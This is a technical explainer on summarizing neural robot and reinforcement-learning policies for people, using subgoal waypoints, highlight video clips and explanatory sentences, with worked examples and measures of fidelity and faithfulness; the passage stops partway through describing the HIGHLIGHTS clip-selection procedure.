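# Explaining neural network policies to people with waypoints, videos and sentences

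## What a neural policy is and what a summary of it must do

A policy is the rule that an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In a neural policy, the rule is a trained neural network. Nobody can tell how such a network will behave by reading its weights, so researchers give people a summary in place of the policy itself. The summary can be a list of places the robot will pass through, a video of chosen moments, or a sentence. Much of this work belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, which studies how to explain the actions of agents that learned by trial and reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in this field.

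### An arm that learns to open a door

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (Gu, Holly and colleagues, 2016) describes how a robot arm with seven joints learned to pull a door open without human demonstrations. The experiment is old and small, which makes it useful for learning the vocabulary.

Twenty times a second the arm's controller takes in 21 numbers: seven joint angles, the seven speeds at which those angles are changing, three coordinates for the hook at the end of the arm, and four numbers from an orientation sensor on the back of the door. These make up the *observation*. The *state* is the complete condition of arm and door, including anything the sensors miss, such as a stiff hinge. The network's output, the *action*, is a speed for each of the seven joints. After every action the arm receives a *reward*, a single number that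 the experimenters defined roughly like this:

$$r = -c_1\,(\text{distance from hook to handle}) + c_2\,(\text{progress of the door towards open}) - c_3\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the action and the $c$'s are constants. The arm loses points while the hook is away from the handle and when it moves fast, and gains points as the door swings the right way. Training adjusts the network to maximize the sum of rewards over time, called the *return*. Gu and colleagues discounted rewards by 2% per step, so a reward one second away counted about two thirds as much as an immediate one.

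The *Q-value* of an action is the agent's estimate of the return it will collect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. When the hook is a centimetre from the handle, closing the gap has a higher Q-value than swinging away. In this system, the Q-values for any one observation form a dome over the possible joint speeds, with the policy's choice at the top.

A *rollout* is one run of the policy in its environment, recorded as a sequence of observations and actions. In one experiment, two robot arms pooled their experience, and after about two and a half hours of practice the policy opened a door in 20 out of 20 trials. The door was in the same place every time, so these rollouts show that the policy can open it there, but they give very little evidence about whether it could open a door ten centimetres to the left.

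### Why the network is hard to read

People can read some policies. If each joint speed were a weighted sum of the inputs, an engineer could look up how much the door's angle affects the elbow's movement. Gu and colleagues tried roughly this kind of policy in simulation. At its best, it pulled the door open in 5% of test runs and pushed it open in 40%, while the neural networks reached 100% on both. They claimed only that a generic linear policy fails, not that every simple policy would. The network that worked has two layers of 100 units and about 13,000 weights, and every input affects every output through them, so no single weight represents the handle.

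Newer policies take in far more information. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors using colour camera images. Their network also keeps a memory of earlier images, so the same view can lead to different movements depending on what came before.

Many current systems are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet, and training it further on recordings of robots at work (*AnyCamVLA*, 2026). The VLA takes in camera images and a written instruction, usually with the robot's joint readings, and outputs robot actions. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies a VLA that reads an image of 224 by 224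 pixels, some 150,000 numbers, and outputs ten time steps of movement at once. Some VLAs also write out a plan in words before they act, a step researchers call embodied chain of thought.

A bigger problem than the network's size is that its response is not proportional to its input, so a small change in the input can lead to a different action. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed this early on with deliberately altered images in four Atari games. Changes that aren't designed to fool the network can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues moved the camera in a simulator but left the arm, the objects and the instruction unchanged, so the correct action stayed the same. For a policy trained with one fixed camera, success fell from 91.1% to 16.8%. More training can repair much of this. When the researchers showed the network pairs of views of the same physical state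 and penalised it for treating them differently, success with moved cameras rose to 87.2%. (They blanked out the robot's wrist camera throughout, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for robots that keep it.) The robot's starting pose matters in a similar way. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), the average robustness score of two VLAs ranged from 13.6 to 89.0 depending on how the experimenters set that pose.

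Continuous actions are harder to summarize than the discrete moves of most game-playing agents. An agent in Pac-Man picks from a handful of moves, so an observer can at least ask which one it will make in each situation. The arm picks seven speeds from a continuum, so its possible actions cannot be listed, and it may never take exactly the same action in two situations.

A network also has an output for every possible input, including those nobody has tried. Xue and colleagues trained several versions of their humanoid policy, varying how much the simulated doors differed in appearance, and tested them on surfaces that were not used in training. The version trained without that variety opened between 5% and 20% of doors, depending on the type of door, while the version trained with the full range of textures and lighting opened between 81% and 86%. Presumably every version could open the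 doors it was trained on, and videos of them doing so would have looked much the same.

### Three signals, built in or added afterwards

Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the problem as a gap between what a robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. People narrow the gap a little just by watching the robot practise and correcting it, which they call implicit communication. Explicit communication means extracting a signal meant to inform a person, and they give three examples. The first is a sequence of waypoints, the intermediate positions or states that the agent is meant to pass through. For a robot arm opening a door, these might be reaching the handle, turning it and pulling. The second is a video of critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference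 to expected reward. The third is a sentence that explains the policy.

The review also sorts methods by when they produce the signal. *Pre-hoc* methods build the policy from parts a person can understand, such as a high-level network that sets subtasks and a low-level network that moves the joints to complete them. *Post-hoc* methods leave training unchanged and process the finished policy. *Wrappers* fall between the two. They convert a trained network into a readable structure chosen in advance, such as the decision tree whose choices best match the network's. Saulières makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "intrinsic" and "post-hoc".

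The review lists waypoints among the pre-hoc methods, and videos and sentences among the post-hoc ones, but this grouping only reflects what people had built by 2023. A VLA that writes its plan before moving has a built-in sentence, and a program can extract waypoints from a finished policy. The distinction between built-in and added signals still matters because the low-level network steers towards a built-in waypoint. A signal derived afterwards is separate from the policy and may not match it, so somebody has to check. Even a built-in signal leaves the low-level network as opaque as it was.

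Habibian and colleagues point out that all of these signals involve a trade-off. A person can interpret a simple signal quickly, but a richer one gives a more complete and accurate view of what the robot has learned. Every method faces this trade-off because people could not make use of thousands of raw parameters.

### A summary as a message

A summary works like a message. Someone encodes the policy in a short form, a person decodes it into expectations of what the robot will do, and a researcher can compare those expectations with the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, wrote this down for summaries that consist of example situations, each with the action the agent takes there:

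$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\ \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

The agent's true policy is $\pi^*$, and $T$ is a summary of it with $k$ examples. $M$ is a *reader model*, an assumption about how a person gets from a summary to predictions. Applying $M$ to $T$ gives $\hat{\pi}$, the policy as the reader would reconstruct it, and $\rho$ measures how similar $\hat{\pi}$ is to $\pi^*$. The best summary of a given length is the one with the highest similarity under $M$. The same scheme applies to waypoints and sentences if $T$ stands for any message of limited length, not just a list of examples.

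How useful a summary is depends heavily on $M$. Lage and colleagues simulated two kinds of reader. An imitating reader looks for the most similar example and expects the same action. A goal-inferring reader works out which rewards the agent must be pursuing (inverse reinforcement learning) and then plans accordingly. In a small grid world where the colour of each tile determined its reward, a goal-inferring reader predicted 91% of the agent's remaining actions from a summary made for it, while an imitating reader predicted 24% from the same summary. Lage and colleagues picked this summary because it showed the contrast well, but across their three test environments, a reader the summary was not made for almost always did worse.

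They then showed summaries to 147 people, who predicted the agent's action in nine new situations. In a simulator of HIV treatment, with the medical names disguised, people were right 33% to 45% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%, and simulated readers with a matching summary reached 67% to 78%. Most participants there said they had looked for similar examples, and they did better with summaries made for imitating readers. In the grid world, the type of summary made no significant difference, but the way people reasoned mattered. Those who described inferring the agent's goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described comparing examples. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colour counted.

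A summary can encode a policy well and still fail, because readers bring features, habits and beliefs that the encoding did not account for. A paper on policy summarization in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises earlier methods for ignoring what the person already believes, and proposes choosing examples by Bayesian inference.

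### Fidelity, faithfulness and comprehensibility

*Fidelity* is how well the predictions that someone draws from a summary match what the policy does, over a stated set of situations. For policies that choose among a few actions, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses a simple formula, the share of situations in which an interpretable stand-in and the original policy choose the same action. In the notation above:

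$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi^*(s)\}$$

The term in braces is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An exact match is too strict for the door-opening arm, so a measure of closeness between joint speeds has to replace it. The choice of $S$ deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a fidelity of 95% over situations with the camera in its usual place may not hold after someone has bumped the camera.

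Fidelity also differs from performance, and *ReShap* (2026) rightly reports the two separately for its interpretable stand-ins. In the HIV simulator, one of Lage and colleagues' simulated readers reconstructed a policy that came close to the original in expected return but predicted its individual actions badly. A person standing next to a robot arm needs to know where the arm will go, and a different policy that performs equally well doesn't tell them that.

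A stated reason or a predicted picture is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action, so correct predictions are not enough. Suppose a VLA is told to "pick up the alphabet soup" and does, and a summary says it ​did so because the instruction named the soup. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of explanation on VLAs in simulation in *LIBERO-Plus*. One of the VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary tasks. When they deleted the instruction, its success rate barely changed on one set of object-handling tasks but dropped on longer tasks. When they changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the models they tested still tended to go for the original object.

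The explanation has excellent fidelity over ordinary rollouts, because the robot takes the soup as predicted. But it is a false, or at best badly incomplete, account of why the robot does so. Nobody could have discovered this by watching more ordinary rollouts. The experimenters found it only when they widened $S$ to include instructions that conflicted with the robot's usual behavior.

*Comprehensibility* is how correctly, and with how much effort, people can use a summary. Tasks measure it better than opinions do, since a person may like an explanation and learn nothing from it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about each summary and rated its quality. In the SILVER study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning were given a decision tree and some situations from the game MsPacman, and had to say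 which action the tree would choose. This tests whether they can read the tree. They could answer every question correctly even if the tree didn't match the neural policy, which is a question of fidelity. The *ReShap* study, which recorded time and trust as well as answers, described its situations with entries such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". A reader can use such entries to follow a tree without knowing what is happening in the game.

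### Three questions people bring to a summary

Saulières sorts explanations by what they explain: the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. A slightly different division is useful for someone who has to work with a robot.

Someone deciding whether to install the arm wants to know what it does in general, such as whether it can open doors with stiff handles or doors that open the other way. An answer must be faithful to the policy across a wide range of situations, and it should include those where the arm fails.

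Someone who has just seen the arm stop short of the handle wants to know why. Faithfulness matters most for this question, because a plausible but false reason will lead the engineer to repair the wrong part. Lage and colleagues describe behaviour and leave causes to other methods, so even a perfect summary of their kind would not explain the stop.

Someone standing in the doorway wants to know what the arm will do next. They need a summary that is accurate about this one situation over the next few seconds, and that they can read before the arm moves. A description of the policy's general habits is of little use to them then, and so is a true account of its reasons if it arrives late.

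## Waypoints that show where the policy is heading

Someone near a robot may only have time to look at a few marked positions, or waypoints, that show where it is heading. Researchers obtain waypoints in three ways. They can build the policy in two levels, so that one network sets waypoints for another, train a single policy to output waypoints itself, or record a rollout and keep only the few points needed to redraw it. The resulting pictures look alike, but how closely the waypoints are linked to the robot's movement varies a lot, and so does how much a person should trust them.

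### A network that sets subgoals for another network

In a two-level policy, a high-level network receives the observation and the final goal and outputs a *subgoal*, an intermediate result for the low-level network to achieve. The low-level network receives the observation and the subgoal and outputs the movement. With $o$ for the observation, $g$ for the final goal, $w$ for the subgoal and $a$ for the action, the policy factorises as

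$$p(w, a \mid o, g) = \pi_{\text{high}}(w \mid o, g)\;\pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid o, w)$$

The final goal $g$ does not appear in the low-level factor, so the low-level network gets information about the goal only through $w$. A dot drawn at $w$ therefore marks the target the robot is actually steering towards. The high-level network usually sets $w$ once and keeps it for many steps.

Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019), in *Dot-to-Dot*, built such a policy for simulated robots. In two of their tasks, an arm had to push a cube to a target on a table or lift it to one in the air. Only reaching the target counted as success, which makes learning slow because an untrained arm almost never gets the cube there by accident. To make early training easier, they chose random subgoals near the cube's current position, and the low-level network practised moving the cube to them. The last subgoal of every attempt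 was the real target. When the cube ended up somewhere else, the training program often relabelled that spot as the goal, so even a failed attempt taught the networks how to get a cube there. This technique, called hindsight experience replay, was already standard for robots of this kind.

After training, the simulator drew the target as a red dot and the subgoal as a green dot roughly halfway between the cube and the target. In the pushing task, the green dot lay on the tabletop. The high-level network could have placed it in the air or inside the table, but such subgoals had earned low rewards during training. The dot shows only where the cube should go next, so a bystander still has to work out where the elbow will be.

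A single dot doesn't show how close the alternatives were in value, so Beyret and colleagues added a heatmap. They laid a grid over the table and computed the high-level network's Q-value for choosing each cell as the subgoal. After the first round of training, the values were nearly the same everywhere. By the end, they varied widely, with a clear peak midway between the cube and a target in the opposite corner. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a notion of distance that takes friction into account. But the heatmap shows only that the network gives the highest values to subgoals near the middle, and a crude rule such as "aim for the midpoint" would produce much the same heatmap. The researchers also judged the dots by looking at frames themselves and did not test whether other people could use the dots to predict anything.

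Adding the second level had little effect on learning speed. The two-level policy learned the pushing task slightly more slowly than a single-level policy trained with the same relabelling trick, and it learned the lifting task slightly faster.

Subgoals don't have to be positions. Hu and Horii (2026), in *SADP*, describe a subgoal-aware diffusion policy whose subgoals are short phrases. (A diffusion policy produces a movement by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step.) A language model, GPT-4o, splits an instruction such as putting an object in a drawer into an ordered list of commands: line up with the handle, grasp it, pull, and so on. The policy receives the full instruction, the active command and a three-dimensional scan of the relevant objects. It outputs a movement and, alongside it, a continuation score:

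$$p_t = \sigma(W c_t + b)$$

Here $c_t$ is the vector that encodes everything the policy has received, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the current command is still in progress. When the score drops below 0.2, the program moves on to the next command in the list. An automatic planner had generated the demonstrations one command at a time, so Hu and Horii could label the training data without manual annotation, giving the final frame of each segment the label 0 and every other frame the label 1.

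Unlike the low-level network in *Dot-to-Dot*, this policy also receives the full instruction when it chooses an action, so it could in principle act without using the active command. An ablation suggests that it does use the command. When Hu and Horii trained a version that withheld the command from the part of the network that produces movements, average success on six simulated tasks fell from 79.2% to 66.1%. TARAD, their earlier policy without subgoals, reached 77.2%. Results for single tasks varied by as much as 18 points between training runs, so the two-point lead over TARAD is effectively a tie. A person can therefore follow the current stage on a screen without the robot performing worse.

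The displayed stage is sometimes out of date. On recorded demonstrations that Hu and Horii held out of training, the score signalled the end of a command at exactly the right frame 79.4% of the time on average. It fired early in 4.0% of cases and had not fired by the final frame in 16.6%, or 34.4% for opening a drawer. When a human operator did the switching instead, average success rose to 84.4%, so late or missing switches reduce the robot's success as well as misinform the reader. Hu and Horii note that the accuracy of the displayed stage during live runs has not yet been measured.

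In one failed run, the gripper slipped off a drawer handle halfway through the pull. The continuation score stayed high and the active command was still to open the drawer, so an observer could see where the job had stalled. The display did not show why, because it would look the same if the drawer were stuck, or if the drawer were open and the switch had failed to fire.

### Waypoints as part of the output

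Many driving networks output waypoints, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller turns them into steering and braking. These waypoints are the policy's action, so nobody has to extract them. If a network outputs waypoints 5, 9, 12 and 14 metres ahead at half-second intervals, the gaps shrink from 5 metres to 2, so the car should slow from 10 metres per second to 4. A passenger who sees the waypoints bunching up can tell that the car is about to brake. The network outputs new waypoints many times during a drive, so the car may never reach the last one in any set.

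Robot arms can do something similar with a camera image. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, trained a VLA that outputs a path before it moves. The model works in three steps. It first produces 100 codes that together describe a rough depth map of the scene. Next comes the path, one to five points in the image, each a pair of whole numbers between 0 and 255. The model then outputs the movement. With $o$ for the camera image, $g$ for the written instruction, $d$ for the depth codes and $w$ for the path:

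$$p(d, w, a \mid o, g) = p(d \mid o, g)\; p(w \mid o, g, d)\; p(a \mid o, g, d, w)$$

The first point on the path is the gripper's current position. The remaining points are where the model predicts the gripper will be at equal time intervals until the end of the task. The training examples were generated automatically from recorded robot runs. An existing vision-language model located the gripper in each frame, and a program joined these positions into a path of at most five points.

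Five points are too few to show a detour between two neighbouring points. The recordings that Lee and colleagues collected themselves last 112 time steps on average, so neighbouring points are 28 steps apart at the start of a typical recording. The points also don't show how many seconds each interval lasts, although a person can see that the gripper will travel further in one interval than in the next.

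A second difference from *Dot-to-Dot* is that the action, in the last factor of the equation, depends on the image, the instruction and the depth codes as well as the path. Training encourages the action to agree with the path, since both come from the same recording, but the model could work out the action directly from the image without using the path. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

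Lee and colleagues compared two ways of redirecting a real robot arm. They gave the arm 100 demonstrations of picking up a clean bowl or a dirty one, and then an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl". Once the model had drawn a path towards one bowl, people tried to redirect it to the other, either by sketching a new path on the camera image or by rewording the instruction. The arm scored 75% with a sketch, 33 percentage points more than with new wording. Each condition had 15 trials. Since 75% of 15 is not a whole number, the researchers presumably gave credit for partial success.

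So a path drawn by a person does change the motion, but through a separate input. The program paints the sketch onto the camera image, and the model goes straight from the altered image to a movement, without producing depth codes or a path of its own:

$$p(a \mid o^{+}, g)$$

where $o^{+}$ is the image with the sketch on it. Lee and colleagues had trained the model for this with millions of examples in which the correct path was already painted on. The result shows that people can steer the arm by drawing. It leaves open whether the path that the model writes for itself controls its actions. To find out, someone would have to overwrite the model's own path, leave the image and instruction alone, and see whether the arm follows the altered path or goes where it would have gone anyway.

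A vote on path quality has a similar gap. Ten people wrote 87 instructions for 30 pictures from the internet, and participants cast more than 1,000 votes comparing the paths that different models drew. They preferred MolmoAct's paths to those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, general-purpose models of the time, and of HAMSTER, a model built to draw paths for a separate low-level policy to carry out. The votes show that MolmoAct's paths looked sensible, but they don't measure fidelity because no robot moved.

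### Cutting a recorded path down to its corners

Even when a policy outputs only joint speeds, anyone can record a rollout and look for the few points that are enough to redraw its path. *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding these points, though its aim was to help robots learn better from human demonstrations. A robot that copies a demonstration step by step makes small errors at each step, and these add up over several hundred steps. If it only has to predict the next waypoint, it makes far fewer decisions.

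Their method keeps the smallest set of recorded positions $W$ such that a line drawn through them stays close to the whole recording:

$$\min_{W}\ |W| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i}\ \operatorname{dist}\big(x_i,\ L(W)\big) \le \eta$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th recorded position, $L(W)$ is the chain of straight lines through the chosen waypoints, and $\eta$ is the tolerance. The constraint uses the largest distance because the average could be small even if the chain missed the one position that mattered, such as the position at the moment of the grasp.

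Suppose the hook of the door-opening arm moves 8 cm towards the door, hops 1 cm on the way to clear a cable, and then rises 6 cm to the handle. With the horizontal position first and the height second, in centimetres, the recording is

$$(0,0),\ (2,0),\ (4,1),\ (6,0),\ (8,0),\ (8,3),\ (8,6)$$

Take a tolerance of 1.5 cm. A straight line from the first point to the last passes 4.8 cm from the corner at (8, 0), so two waypoints are not enough. With one waypoint added between the ends, the errors are:

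| Added waypoint | Largest distance from the recording to the line |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4.2 cm |
| (4, 1) | 3.7 cm |
| (6, 0) | 1.9 cm |
| (8, 0) | 1.0 cm |
| (8, 3) | 2.8 cm |

Only the corner brings the error under 1.5 cm. The summary therefore has three waypoints, (0, 0), (8, 0) and (8, 6), which form an L on its side.

With a lower tolerance of 0.5 cm, the corner alone is no longer enough, because it leaves an error of 1.0 cm at the top of the hop. Any other single point leaves a larger error. Adding (4, 1) to the corner brings the error within the limit, with the recorded points on either side of the hop 0.49 cm from the line. The summary now has four waypoints: (0, 0), (4, 1), (8, 0) and (8, 6). Someone who wants to know whether the cable is safe needs this version, because in the three-point summary the arm appears to go straight through the cable.

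A real recording has hundreds of positions, too many to try every combination, so Shi and colleagues break the problem into pieces. If a straight line between the two ends of a stretch is within the tolerance, the program keeps just the ends. If not, it tries cutting the stretch at each position in between, solves the two parts in the same way, and keeps the cut that needs the fewest waypoints. It stores the answer for each stretch to avoid solving it again.

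Whoever makes the summary chooses the tolerance. *Single-Shot Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems for Long-Horizon Manipulation Tasks* (2024), which reuses the method, describes this as the user's decision about how precisely to reproduce the motion. Shi and colleagues suggest aiming for about one waypoint per eight recorded steps, and found that anything from one in five to one in fifteen tends to work. Their advice is for training robots. At one in eight, a recording of 400 steps would produce 50 dots, and a person glancing at a display would probably want far fewer.

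The method uses only the robot's own pose and ignores objects. It still finds meaningful points because people tend to move in straight lines through empty space and change direction around important events, such as grasping a cup. Shi and colleagues checked this by replaying 200 recorded demonstrations of a lifting task, with the robot moving from waypoint to waypoint. The robot succeeded more consistently with their waypoints than with a similar number chosen at fixed intervals, or at moments when the arm paused or the gripper opened or closed. Training with the waypoints also raised a real two-armed robot's success rate at making coffee from 36% to 64%.

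The replay test is a good test of a summary because it shows that the waypoints contain enough to repeat the job from the same starting position. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether a person could predict the job from the waypoints, and had no reason to. A few properties of the method would matter to such a person. The distance in the constraint ignores time, so if the arm waits three seconds in front of the door, the waypoints don't show the wait. Shi and colleagues say the approach may not suit tasks that depend on force, since pressing harder doesn't change the arm's position much. For their two-armed robots, they recorded joint angles. A straight line between two sets of joint angles is usually a curve in the room, so a display that joins the hand positions with straight lines would show a path the hand doesn't take.

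It also matters whose path the waypoints come from. *VIEW* (Jonnavittula, Parekh and Losey, 2024) condenses a video of a person doing a task into waypoints for a robot. Ten seconds of video contain 600 frames, most of them redundant, and a handful of hand and object positions capture the point of the demonstration. But the robot almost always fails when it follows the extracted path unchanged, because its gripper is not shaped like a hand and the depth camera adds errors. In the paper's example, it misses the cup entirely. The robot has to search around each waypoint, for up to about 20 attempts, before it succeeds. The original waypoints are therefore a poor guide to what the robot will end up doing, although they summarize what the person did.

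### Landmarks, policy graphs and task orders

Positions become less useful as waypoints when a job gets longer. Someone supervising a robot that tidies a kitchen wants to know that it will empty the sink before it wipes the counter, and its gripper coordinates don't show that. Several kinds of summary use events as waypoints instead.

In automated planning, a *landmark* is a condition that must hold at some point in every successful plan. If a door has a latch, turning the handle is a landmark for opening it. A planner with a complete model of the door can sometimes prove this. For a neural policy, an observer can usually say only that the handle turned in every successful rollout so far. This is a weaker claim, because the policy may have another way of opening the door that nobody has seen yet.

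A *policy graph* includes the alternatives. An analyst picks a small set of abstract states, such as "hook on handle", "handle turned" and "hook slipped", runs the policy many times, and counts how often it passes from one state to another. The estimated probability of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s) = \frac{n(s \to s')}{n(s)}$$

where $n(s \to s')$ is the number of times that step occurred and $n(s)$ is the number of times the policy left state $s$. If the hook was on the handle in 100 rollouts, turned it in 90 and slipped in 10, the graph has one arrow labelled 90% and another labelled 10%. Topin and Veloso introduced graphs of this kind in 2019. The reader learns from them that the hook sometimes slips. They do not learn when, unless the analyst has chosen states that separate a dry handle from a greasy one.

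The graphs grow quickly when there are several robots. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* found this for teams in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. For a simulated search-and-rescue team of nine robots with seven tasks, the separate graphs for each robot had a total of 534 nodes over 100 runs. The paper proposes replacing them with a diagram of task order. A program reads each robot's list of completed tasks, creates one node per task, notes which robots took part, and draws an arrow from each task to the next one on that robot's list. If robot 1 did A, then C, then D, robot 2 did B and then C, and robot 3 did A and then D, the program draws arrows from A to C, from B to C, from C to D and from A to D. It then deletes the arrow from A to D, because the route through C already shows that A comes before D. There is no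 arrow between A and B because no robot's list shows which came first.

For the team of nine, such a diagram has eight nodes on average. Comparing this with 534 overstates the method's advantage, because each diagram covers one run, whereas the graphs cover 100. In that scenario, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, although many had a similar structure. The study suggests showing the most frequent diagram when people want to know about future behaviour, but this is little help when every diagram occurs only once.

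The study's 20 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, answered six questions with each kind of summary, such as whether a certain robot can do a certain task or whether one task must always come before another. For the new summary, they saw a table of robots and tasks, a list of ordering rules derived from the diagrams, and the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods, but not the diagrams themselves. They got 4.25 questions right on average with this summary and 3.1 with the separate graphs, in about the same time. They rated the new summary higher for completeness, but there was no significant difference on the other six rating scales, including understanding and trust. The authors suspect that people liked the familiar flowchart look of the graphs.

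Part of the gain may come from avoiding a mistake that separate graphs for each robot can cause. Suppose two robots fight two fires, one in the east and one in the west. In 80 of 100 runs they split up, with each robot going east in 40 of them, and in the other 20 they both go east. Each robot therefore goes east in 60 runs, so two separate graphs that highlight the most likely choice suggest that both will go east, which happens in only 20 runs. A summary of the team's joint plans would show that the robots usually split up.

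### Drawing the waypoints in the room

A person standing beside the arm can't use a list of coordinates, so the waypoints need to be displayed. A screen shows the path from one angle, which can hide an error towards or away from the camera. An augmented reality headset avoids this by drawing each waypoint in the room where the arm will go, so the wearer can walk around the path and look at it from the side. To place the waypoints, the headset tracks its own position in the room and converts the robot's coordinates into its own.

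The benefit of augmented reality over a screen is unclear. Habibian and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Diehl and colleagues in which people judged whether simulated robot trajectories were correct. They made errors at the same rate with a headset as with a screen, though they preferred the headset and found it more natural. Augmented reality may help more with other tasks, such as watching the arm and the display at the same time.

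Users can also give input through a headset. In a 2018 system by Liu and colleagues, users saw the hierarchy of subtasks that a robot had learned from demonstrations and could change individual subtasks in the display. Mullen and colleagues (2021) combined a headset with a wristband that vibrated when the robot was uncertain about its next action. According to the review, human-robot teams performed better with both devices than with either one alone. A plausible reason is that a vibration is harder to ignore than waypoints in a headset.

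Paths in a camera image, such as MolmoAct's, are harder to place in a room. Each point has only two coordinates, and many positions in space share them. A gripper 10 cm to the right of centre and 50 cm away appears at the same spot in the image as one 20 cm to the right and a metre away. The model's depth map does not show which position is meant, because it describes the surfaces visible now, and a future gripper position may be in mid-air. A path that passes above a glass would look the same as one that goes through it if both were projected onto the table.

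### When the robot does not follow the dots

A robot may not reach a waypoint even when it really is the low-level network's target. In the third task in *Dot-to-Dot*, a simulated hand had to turn a cube to a given orientation, which meant controlling 20 joint movements at once. The high-level network set an intermediate orientation, but the hand ran out of time before reaching it, and the program switched to the final goal. The hand then completed the task. Beyret and colleagues point out that the missed subgoal had helped, since one side of the cube was already facing the right way, but for an onlooker it was still a wrong prediction. A developer can measure how well waypoints predict the robot's movement by counting how many of the displayed waypoints it comes within a stated distance of. The count depends partly on the controller. Waypoints lie further apart than the steps of the original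 recording, so Shi and colleagues had to give the controller extra time to reach them.

A single list of waypoints also can't show how a policy's actions depend on conditions. A door-opening policy may pull the door if it moves and go back to the handle if it doesn't, but the list can show only one of these. MolmoAct and the driving networks partly solve this by producing a new path as the situation changes, so the viewer sees the new branch once the policy has taken it. Hu and Horii's policy can only move forward through its list of commands. If a toy falls out of the box after the display has moved on to closing the lid, there is no command for picking it up again.

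Averaging rollouts that branch can produce a path that none of them took. If half pass to the left of a vase and half to the right, the average path goes through the vase. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in training. Different demonstrations of the same task can yield different waypoints, and a simple network that learned to predict a single best answer did worse with waypoints than without them. A network that could represent up to five alternatives did better with them. In a display, two faint paths are likewise more accurate than one bold path between them.

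Finally, the subgoal may not be something a person can see. In many hierarchical policies, the high-level network learns its own code during training, so the subgoal is a vector of numbers that only the low-level network can use and that can't be drawn directly. Sometimes a decoder can turn the code into a picture. MolmoAct's depth codes are meaningless as numbers from 1 to 128, but another network can turn 100 of them back into a picture of the scene. A developer can also show recorded situations that have similar vectors, although people then have to guess what those situations have in common.

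An experiment by Hu and Horii suggests that making subgoals readable need not hurt a policy's performance. They replaced the phrases describing the subgoals with stage numbers, each of which the network represented as 128 learned values. Average success fell from 79.2% to 64.4%, and from 75.0% to 41.7% in a task where the robot had to push a block several times. Their explanation is that repeated pushes share the same phrase, so the policy can learn from all of them together, whereas the numbers made each push look like a new kind of action.

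## Videos of selected past behaviour

Waypoints show where a robot is heading, but not how it responds when the handle slips or the door sticks. A video of recorded rollouts shows this, and watching one takes no training. But there is so much footage that somebody has to choose what people see. The door-opening arm picks an action 20 times a second, so ten minutes of video contain 12,000 decisions, many of them made in empty space on the way to the handle. Those ten minutes still cover only a tiny fraction of the situations the policy could meet.

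*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) formalises this choice. A program runs the agent and may keep $k$ clips, each containing $l$ consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. Together, $k$ and $l$ limit how long the summary takes to watch. The paper uses clips rather than still images because a single moment from a self-driving car's journey means little without what came before and after. The summary is modelled on a sports scout's video of a player's best moments, but it should also include the agent's failures.

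Each of these clips shows the agent's actual past behaviour, whereas some newer policies generate videos of predicted events. The summary can still mislead, because viewers have to guess the rest of the agent's behaviour from five clips.

### Choosing clips by what is at stake

The HIGHLIGHTS program gives every state a score for importance:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

One way to choose clips is to measure, at each moment, the gap between the agent's Q-values for its best and worst actions. The gap is large when one wrong move would greatly reduce the return. If every action leads to about the same return, the gap is small and the moment is not worth a clip.

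Suppose, to keep the numbers manageable, that the door-opening arm chooses among four moves. Here are its Q-values in three invented states:

| State | Push | Pull | Raise | Lower | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in empty space, far from the door | 60 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 60 − 57 = 3 |
| Hook on the handle, door half open | 70 | 90 | 20 | 85 | 90 − 20 = 70 |
| Hook just above the handle | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 − 30 = 50 |

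If the program could show only one clip, it would select the one with the door half open, where raising the hook would lift it off the handle. A second clip would show the hook just above the handle.

The program selects clips while the agent is running. In their experiments, Amir and Amir asked for five clips of 40 states each from 50 simulated games, and the program worked like this:

1. After every move, it computes the importance of the current state. It always keeps the latest 40 states in memory.
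2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets a place only if it is more important than the least important one there, which it replaces.
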